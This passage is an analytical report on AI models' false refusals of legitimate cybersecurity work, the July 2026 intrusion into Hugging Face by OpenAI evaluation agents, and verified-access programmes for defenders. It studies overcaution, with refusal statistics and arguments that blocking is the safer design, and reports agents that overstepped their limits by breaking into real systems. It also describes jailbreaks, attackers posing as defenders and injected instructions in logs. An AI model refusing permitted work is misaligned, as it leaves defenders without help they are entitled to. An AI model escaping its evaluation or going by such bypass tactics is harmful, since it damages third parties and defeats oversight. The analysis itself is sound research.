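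Part of the difference comes from how the study sorted requests. Many requests fit several tasks, and the software assigned each one to the first match on a fixed list, with log analysis last. A question about signs of malware in a log was therefore classed as malware analysis, and one about a break-in as incident response. Only requests that mentioned nothing more alarming were left for log analysis. A request could also get that label just by naming Splunk, a common log tool, so a question about installing it would count.

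Real investigators paste in whole logs, including the attacker's commands. Many providers have also since added a separate classifier to their guardrails. The zero refusal rate therefore shows at most that models from 2024 answered innocuous questions about logs.

### False refusals in newer models

Meta had proposed a measure of false refusal two years earlier, in *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). The paper used harmless security requests that a model might mistake for malicious ones, and defined the false refusal rate as the share that a model declines. Several models stayed below 15%, but CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. The paper plotted this rate against how often the model helped with real attacks. Later tests also treated the two as a trade-off, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of test prompts.

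False refusal rates in tests of newer models range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on which requests the testers count as legitimate. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports rates at the low end. On the company's own set of hacking tasks, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the benign requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. But Grok 4.6 helped with only 6.9% of the dual-use requests in the same test, compared with between 22.8% and 35.7% for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Penetration testers make dual-use requests as part of their job, so a model that refuses no benign requests might still refuse most of theirs.

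The highest refusal rates come from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents running on eight models were asked to test harmless dummy servers that appeared under the addresses of real organisations. Nemotron Super refused 3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time. Refusing to attack what looks like a hospital's website is sensible if the agent can't check whether it is real, but Jones and colleagues note that the agents could have looked more closely at the target and rarely did. The strictness was also unreliable, because with pages from real production sites, six of the eight models refused in at most 5% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused. These models have since been replaced, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with many false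 refusals is good at stopping attacks. *RefusalBench* (2026) similarly found, for biology, that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading.

In ordinary programming, false refusals are rare unless someone adds a badly designed safeguard. *SkillShield* (2026) gave six models 731 harmless coding tasks, and none of the five existing defences it tested caused any safety refusals. One version of its own protective instructions, built from broad lessons about past failures, made Qwen3 refuse 16.3% of the tasks. With a version that named specific dangerous commands, the rate was 0.27%.

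Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish trends, which are hard to convert into a refusal rate. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so a security team could trigger the safeguards far more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that security blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November. None of these figures separates false refusals from correct ones.

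Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser guardrails for vetted users, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) interprets Anthropic's footnote to mean that security safeguards caused the gap by acting on tasks with no security content.

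The direction of change also varies. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and can hinder harmless users. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both harmful requests and unnecessary refusals, but that result covers all subjects, and performance on security requests may have worsened.

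### Three steps in a row

Refusals could add up in an agent's work, because one job involves many requests. Campbell and colleagues give the example of an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. Suppose each step consists of one request, with the study's refusal rates for incident response, malware analysis and hardening. If the refusals are independent, the share of jobs that finish without one is

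(1 − 0.189) × (1 − 0.343) × (1 − 0.438) ≈ 0.30

So about 30% of jobs would finish without a refusal, even though the model answers most requests at each step. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Jobs that get through all three steps |
|---|---|
| Refusals are independent | 30% |
| Refusals fall on the same jobs as far as possible | 56% |
| Refusals never fall on the same job | 3% |
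| Refusals are independent, and the agent retries each refused step once with the same odds | 69% |

Refusals are probably not independent, mainly because an agent usually runs on one model, and some models refuse much more than others. If each model's refusal rate on every task scaled with its overall refusal rate, an agent would finish about 9% of jobs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% with GPT-4o and 56% with Llama. The average is about 34%, slightly above the figure for independent refusals, but the differences between models are much larger.

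The steps also concern the same intrusion, and Campbell and colleagues found that refused requests tend to resemble one another. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. An agent that carries the malware's code in its prompt from one step to the next may therefore be refused at every step. That would push the result towards 56%. But a real step takes many requests, and each is another chance of refusal.

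Whether an agent can rephrase or retry a refused request depends on how it was built, although Campbell and colleagues say that agents can't. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, normally ends a run at the first refusal it detects, but on its defensive tasks a run could still earn points after a refusal if a later or retried attempt succeeded. A retry with identical wording may well meet the same refusal, so the 69% is optimistic. The more serious danger is an agent that reports the system as hardened when the model refused the last step. As with scanners, software outside the model has to check that each step produced a result.

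### Are some false refusals worth it?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the low-risk requests in the margin.

Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's, and says this allowed it to offer the model's other abilities widely. If the realistic alternative is giving the model to only a few selected organisations, most defenders are better off with one that sometimes refuses. Fable also passes blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, so the defender still gets an answer unless Opus refuses too. OpenAI accepts a similar trade-off. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most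 powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that its limits on GPT-6 Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, but argued that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

Campbell and colleagues object that guardrails burden defenders rather than attackers, since attackers can use models without guardrails while defenders in ordinary companies can't. The objection is strongest when a guardrail blocks something that attackers can easily get elsewhere. This happened with Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could find the same software flaws, but still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests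 during routine coding and debugging, so it inconveniences ordinary programmers while taking little away from attackers. That may still have been a reasonable trade-off if the classifier helped to get the export controls lifted, since until then nobody could use the model.

The trade-off looks better for abilities that attackers can't find in other models. Anthropic applies this test to software flaws, aiming to block Fable 5 only from finding those that other widely available models would miss. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing until it has better ways to recognise legitimate users. If such a block stops a professional's legitimate request, Anthropic wouldn't count it as a false positive, because the classifier worked as intended.

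The same argument gives little support for refusing the tasks in the competition study. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering and defensive configuration as benign uses with little or no chance of abuse, and says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. These refusals protect nobody directly and happen because a classifier can't tell the tasks from more dangerous work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing each request's contribution to an attack and its possible harm against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Hardening a server would easily pass this test.

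Better classifiers can also reduce how often defenders are refused. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, despite the 60% fall in security blocks. If that is right, most of the removed blocks added no protection.

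## The Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems by an AI agent and needed AI models to read a long attack log. The company hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Commercial models refused much of the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been evaluating for hacking ability with their refusals reduced.

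### How the monitoring caught it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits AI with detecting the break-in. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to triage server logs, flagged the intrusion based on a combination of signals.

Hugging Face published its fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It makes the monitoring look less successful, judging by the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several layers of monitoring produced signals, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was running.

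The attack ran for more than four days. An extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first recovered action to early on Thursday 9 July and the last to the afternoon of Monday 13 July. By noze's count, 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions were on the Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

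The agents may have started probing the site much earlier. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that they had hijacked user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. Although the case is decent evidence that AI triage can notice an intrusion, it therefore does little to show that triage can do so in time.

### What the hosted models refused

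While stopping the intrusion, the team recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine the agent had used as a base. The logs were an unusually direct record of what the agent had done, and the team could compare them with records from its own servers.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with frontier models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's communications, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

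The first disclosure did not name the models. The fuller report, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, says that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". "A large part" isn't a rate, so it can't be compared with the competition study's result. But the report shows that refusals can seriously disrupt a real investigation, which the study could not show.

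According to noze, the guardrails treated reverse engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Judging by Anthropic's list of benign uses, many of the refusals were probably false refusals. If the Opus version was 4.8, which is Fable's fallback for blocked requests, then the fallback failed too.

Real logs may be especially likely to trigger a guardrail that evaluates the whole input at once, as Cohen of JFrog described. A few lines of working exploit code could then block analysis of the thousands of harmless lines around them. Splitting the log into smaller pieces might get more of it analyzed, but the blocked pieces would often be the ones the investigators most needed to understand.

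### What the team got from the log

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had released in June. They ran a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

Agents running on GLM analysed the full log. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces that help responders find other affected machines. The final reconstruction grouped about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters.

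The intruder had encrypted many of its commands and the data it took, and the team also used open-weight models, mainly GLM, to decipher most of this material. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team recovered after decoding. If a search misses a stolen password or key, the company might not know to replace it.

Decoding is a good task for a model that nobody fully trusts, because the results are easy to check by comparing a decoded key with the keys the company issued. Separating real damage from decoys depends more on the model's judgement, so a mistake there would be harder to notice.

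The team concluded that the intruder had accessed five datasets connected with hacking benchmarks, along with some records of search queries. It found no changes to the public models, datasets or software packages. This is the victim's own account, and noze notes that there was still no independent forensic confirmation when the report came out.

Hugging Face says the agents did "in hours what would usually take days". It gives no exact time and had no comparison group, but the claim is plausible given the size of the log. A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The claim probably covers only the first reconstruction, since the full report appeared two weeks after the intrusion ended. Taggart Tech's *Shiny, Sharp Objects* is more sceptical and treats the disclosure as a sign that AI defence is immature.

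In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited GLM only with the analysis and did not name the model behind its monitoring. Some accounts give GLM too much credit. AsiaOne's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), credits it with helping to stop the attack, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writes that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach.

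Hugging Face said a second benefit of running the model itself was that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left its systems. Logs of a break-in can contain working passwords, and sending them to a provider creates another copy during a security incident. This benefit comes from self-hosting, so it would have applied even if the commercial models had answered every question. But a provider receives the data even if a guardrail blocks the answer, and the team had already submitted attack material to the commercial models, so the claim can only refer to the work done with GLM.

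### The providers' replies

Reuters asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their safeguards were hindering security work. OpenAI pointed to its blog post on the incident, and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne. In the post, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders looser guardrails. This could help in Hugging Face's next incident, but the refusals Hugging Face described in detail came from Anthropic's models.

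In response to a different part of the case, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking evaluations for similar escapes and publicly reported unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

Neither company's post announced looser guardrails for incident responders in general. Anthropic later reduced Fable's security blocks, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face's complaint influenced the change.

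In its later technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. It had switched them off to measure what the models could do. The kind of safeguard that hindered the defenders might therefore also have exposed the attack, although detecting it would not necessarily have stopped it.

### Who should control a defender's guardrails?

Cisco Talos used the case to argue that defenders should control their own guardrails. Most security teams can't afford to build or run a frontier model, so they rent one whose guardrails are designed to protect the general public. When the model refuses a task, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and points out that attackers can avoid it by downloading a model with few restrictions.

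Talos thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were so much better. In its view, open-weight models have now closed most of the gap, so defenders get little in return for accepting the restrictions. Talos wants each organisation to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what its AI may do. Each organisation would still have safeguards but would choose its own.

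There is good evidence that attackers have alternatives. The UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards barely impeded its hacking tests of GLM 5.2, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. In September, Anthropic reported that the newer GLM 5.3 had weak safeguards and hacking abilities comparable to its restricted Mythos model's (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

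The Hugging Face case supports only part of Talos's argument. It shows that guardrails can obstruct legitimate work, but the intruder was a commercial company's model with its restrictions deliberately reduced, not a model downloaded by a criminal. Talos also says that changing models delayed the response. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but Hugging Face mentioned no delay in its first disclosure and stressed how fast the analysis was. The team had already begun countering the attack when it obtained the agent's full log, so the refusals probably affected the reconstruction of the attack more than the effort to stop it.

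Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This is compatible with Talos's position, since Talos accepts that guardrails make sense for ordinary business use. A provider can keep strict guardrails for users it doesn't know while a security team runs a different model for its own work.

Others went further. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. Sacks's argument is strong for explaining a log but weaker for building new exploits, because the best hosted models may still be better at that.

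Attackers also pose as defenders, which makes it difficult for providers to decide what to allow. AsiaOne mentions recent breaches in which attackers convinced models that the work was legitimate defense. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, therefore wants providers to change who can use which abilities instead of simply removing the guardrails. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026) accepts refusals of clearly criminal requests but would put more effort into responsible use than into making models safe.

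Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this debate because its business depends on open models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports criticism that the company is also a major distributor of models with no safety layer. These are reasons to be careful with Hugging Face's policy conclusions, but its account of the refusals fits what other security professionals had reported about Fable a month earlier.

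Sherman's lesson for governments is that a US ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM after the American models it tried first had failed. Sherman concedes that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone could exploit later. The argument leaves out American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron Super, which rarely refused in Jones and colleagues' test. It is unknown whether one of those could have done the job as well as GLM.

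### The cost of keeping a model ready

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), written by a Hugging Face employee and published four days after the disclosure, is a practical guide to doing so. The advice is sound, but it is much easier to follow for a company whose business is hosting models.

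aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian research centre imec, compared self-hosted and commercial models on 64 coding tasks in July. GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 40, but GLM needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. A smaller model that fits on one processor solved only about a third of the tasks. GLM took a median of 26 minutes per task, roughly five times as long as Claude Code by aistack's figures.

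These were programming tasks, so a small model might do better at reading logs. The quantised version that Hugging Face used should also need less memory. A commenter on the company's disclosure said four of Nvidia's small desktop machines could run GLM 5.2 well enough for forensic work, but gave no test results.

A team could save money by renting the server only during an incident. At an illustrative price of $5 an hour per processor, a server with eight processors would cost $4,800 for a five-day investigation and about $350,000 for a year. For comparison, Tech Trenches puts one unit of Microsoft's hosted security assistant at around $35,000 a year, though the unit isn't equivalent to a server. Renting on demand does assume that a server will be available when an incident happens.

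Cisco Talos describes four ways to get control of the guardrails, and each has drawbacks:

| Option | What the team gains | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on its own processors | Full control of the model and its rules | High initial cost, months of waiting for hardware, and scarce expertise |
| Bring a model to a hosting company | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared capacity may bring the guardrails back |
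| Use a hosted model and send refused requests to a smaller one | Little initial investment | The two models may understand the same request differently |
| Share a model with other companies in the industry | Members split the cost and set the rules | Members have to agree on rules, and all need the model at once in an industry-wide attack |

The third option is probably the most realistic for a medium-sized company, but it loses Hugging Face's second benefit, because the hosted model receives the data before it refuses the request. It also sends the hardest material to the weaker model. An attacker's text can influence whether a hosted model refuses, so the team should test the fallback as carefully as the main model.

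Most small companies would find none of these options attractive. They would probably do better to hire a forensic firm that already has a suitable model and can spread the cost over many clients. Hugging Face worked with outside specialists despite its own expertise.

Some of the preparation is easy for any team. Talos recommends measuring how often the current model refuses, which a team could do with logs from an old incident after removing any working passwords. noze adds that the incident plan should name a model to use when the usual one refuses, and that the team should test it beforehand. A company that finds its hosted model answers nearly everything may not need a server.

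### Does a model that refuses less obey attackers more?

A self-hosted model that never refuses would still be dangerous if it followed instructions in the log. But a model that refuses less isn't necessarily more likely to follow those instructions. Hijack rates in LogJack varied widely among open-weight models, and in JFrog's test the local Qwen model detected the planted text and didn't refuse.

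A model's refusals and its resistance to injected instructions could still be related in practice. A developer that does little refusal training may also do little training against injected instructions. Removing refusals from a finished model, which Talos mentions as an option, might also affect how the model treats hostile text. A team that uses such a model should measure its hijack rate after the change, since results for the original may no longer apply.

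Hugging Face succeeded with GLM 5.2, but the log was probably a mild test of whether an agent can analyse attack material without being steered by it. The intruder wanted the answers to a benchmark and had little reason to write text for the defenders' agents. An attacker who expects AI analysis would be a harder test, particularly if the defender uses an open-weight model, which the attacker could download and practise on.

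A team that self-hosts also loses any protection that the provider adds around its model, such as the probe in Claude Code's auto mode, and has to supply its own. Because the model runs on the team's own machines, it can work without an internet connection. With a connection, a hijacked agent could send out the credentials that the team had kept from the provider. An agent that reconstructs a timeline needs the log and somewhere to write its findings, but no access to the company's live systems.

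## Verified access for security professionals: the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

Security teams that rely on hosted models can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for verified access, which loosens guardrails for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

### The same request from a tester and a criminal

A penetration tester checking a client's patch and a criminal trying to break in can send a model the same request for an exploit. Anthropic puts exploit development and penetration testing in a category it calls "high-risk dual use". In this category, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and whether that person has permission, and the text of a request can't establish either.

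Attackers also lie about their purpose. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had posed as security researchers and as players in capture-the-flag competitions to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused. The competition story is plausible because players do use exploits. A stated purpose is therefore weak evidence, and a model that gave it much weight would mostly help people who are willing to lie.

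Verified access replaces a user's statement about who they are with evidence that is harder to fake, such as a passport or a business registration. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this to the checks banks make on their customers. A bank has to identify each customer, learn their normal activity, and look more closely at risky customers.

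OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request depends on the user's access. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write detection rules instead, while the version for verified defenders writes the exploit and runs it against a test server. When the user then asks for a test on a live web address, that version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group can use after stronger checks, builds a tool for it.

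The printed request doesn't show that the user has permission to attack that address. OpenAI relies on vetting the user and monitoring the account, so the model may not object if an approved tester types the wrong address.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three tiers, which cover the same models (Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) but differ in how much the guardrails allow.

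Including Mythos in every tier greatly widens access to it. When Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April, only 50 to 60 large companies could use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities*. Six months later, a freelance researcher with a paid plan could apply for access.

Users need no approval to review code, patch known flaws or triage alerts. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules and confirming that reported flaws are real. Anthropic counts incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, but an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by users outside the programme. Malware analysts who join are in effect proving their identity so that classifiers don't mistakenly interrupt benign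 work.

Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, exploit development and the building of attack tools. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

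An individual can apply only for Defense Access and has to show a government photo ID. An organisation gives its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts in certain ways. Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or to a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs all of the following:

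- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a test report, contract or client reference from the past year

Anthropic keeps programme participants' data to monitor for misuse, except when organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos use the programme internally. An older application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement, so the rule has become a little looser. Retention is still awkward for incident responders, whose logs may contain working passwords.

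Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A forensic firm that wants to use the programme for clients has to apply again for each service, and its own staff must run the model and review everything the client receives. These rules affect small companies, which would usually hire such a firm rather than apply themselves.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In May 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the default GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The middle level covered most defensive work, including malware analysis, but its guardrails still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties.

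In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue removes the separate guardrails that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model still refuses some requests because of its training. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured completion rates on advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard guardrails and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

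OpenAI chose requests of the kind that Red exists for, so Blue's tiny gain doesn't show how much it helps with malware analysis or incident response. It does show that removing a classifier achieves little when the model's own training also makes it refuse. The test counted only whether the model answered, so the 95% doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber can tell an authorised request from a criminal one. Although it refuses less, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

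According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, it reduces them only within an organisation that also has Red approval. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard guardrails unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red.

Anyone can use OpenAI's standard models for threat modelling, secure code review and patching. OpenAI prohibits approved users from compromising any system with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. Anthropic bans some activities outright, so a tester with a client's written consent to a denial-of-service test would still break Anthropic's rules, but perhaps not OpenAI's.

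Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI also requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately. Approved users can't extend their access to their own customers, but OpenAI has a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as companies that can build the models into their products and services.

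| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Models with looser guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The same |
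| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Organisations | All of Blue's, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |

For a freelance malware analyst, the schemes differ most in the last column. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model, while a freelancer with OpenAI's Blue access has to choose between an older model and a newer one that refuses more requests.

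### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed riskier requests about security, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Some legitimate security work would therefore go to the weaker model too.

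The classifiers triggered so reliably in Anthropic's own hacking tests that Fable scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic took this as evidence that the safeguard worked. The result also meant that defenders who chose Fable for its skill got little more from it for this kind of work than from the older model.

Protos soon reported that Fable refused to look for flaws in smart contracts, blockchain programs that often control money, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute made a similar complaint about incident response. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards "overly broad", but presented this as a sign of their strength. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

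The US export controls of 12 June, which followed the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable, also covered Mythos 5. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, so could foreign adversaries. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) described the shutdown as an example of the dual-use dilemma, because defenders lost the tool along with attackers.

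Fable returned on 1 July. The episode is a good argument for verified access, because a provider that knows who its users are might be able to exclude some without cutting off the rest.

Some Claude models still fall back to another model for some security requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that Fable 5.2 can help with routine security tasks but that users should expect high fallback rates. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8 for some requests, including those for exploits, penetration tests and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

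Anthropic says that security blocks have fallen since launch, but its guidance for users doesn't give an error rate for the security classifier. Its billing rules provide indirect evidence about that rate. When a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request only in the categories that had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which are biology, the development of frontier AI models, and attempts to copy a model's abilities. Security isn't among them, so the security classifier probably still has a higher false-positive rate than the classifiers for those three categories.

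The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a file can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the block again, because the text that caused it is still in the conversation. An agent that carries a malware sample's code from one step to the next could therefore spend the whole job on Opus, the weaker model.

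Developers who call Fable through the API get no automatic switch unless they set up a fallback. A blocked request returns the usual success code, plus a stop reason that explains the block. A pipeline that ignores the stop reason could treat an unread file as analysed, the same mistake that lets malware through when an AI scanner refuses to analyse it.

Users can see when the fallback happens. Fable originally also had hidden limits on requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic apologised and made them visible after what Willison calls a huge outcry. Visibility matters particularly in security work because an analyst who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote a report can't judge how far to trust it.

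### Misuse prevented and work delayed

Verified access lets a provider keep strict guardrails for unverified users without imposing them on security professionals. Providers will find it hard to measure how much misuse this prevents, because a criminal who gives up on a hosted model may download another one, and the provider won't know what happened next.

Helton's experience in April raises doubts about how strong the checks were at first. Helton tests companies' defences for a living. Claude Code blocked Helton for asking about new settings in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later and warned that ransomware was still prohibited, but Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for Helton.

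This was one user's test of an older model under the old scheme. Helton doesn't report making the same request before the approval, so the gap may already have been in the ordinary guardrails. But the test shows that prohibiting a use doesn't prevent it if the software fails to enforce the ban. The October tiers add more categories for that software to tell apart, and Anthropic says that approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

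Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and on Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has made the second wait longer. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a little over four days. A team that applied when such an attack began might get Defense Access in time for the second half, but would still be waiting for Red Team Access when the attack ended.

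An established security team can avoid the delay by applying before an incident. The delay is worse for people who rarely do security work, such as a small company's administrator who first hears about verified access on the day of a break-in.

Approved accounts are also worth stealing, so both companies attach conditions to them. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI's individual users can't sign in with a password, and those who lose all their sign-in keys may permanently lose the account. These conditions are reasonable, but a company with a security department will find them much easier to meet than a volunteer who maintains free software.

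### Researchers without a public record

Both companies reserve their most permissive tiers for organisations. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but may still meet refusals when doing that work.

Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters, who find flaws in companies' software for a reward, to apply for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real. Exploit development falls under Red Team Access, but the most convincing proof of a flaw is often a small exploit. Whether a hunter can finish a report may therefore depend on whether the classifier treats that proof as confirming a flaw or as developing an exploit.

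Anthropic prefers applicants, including firms, to provide evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This favours people who publish their work over those who do it under confidentiality agreements, and it leaves beginners with no easy way to qualify.

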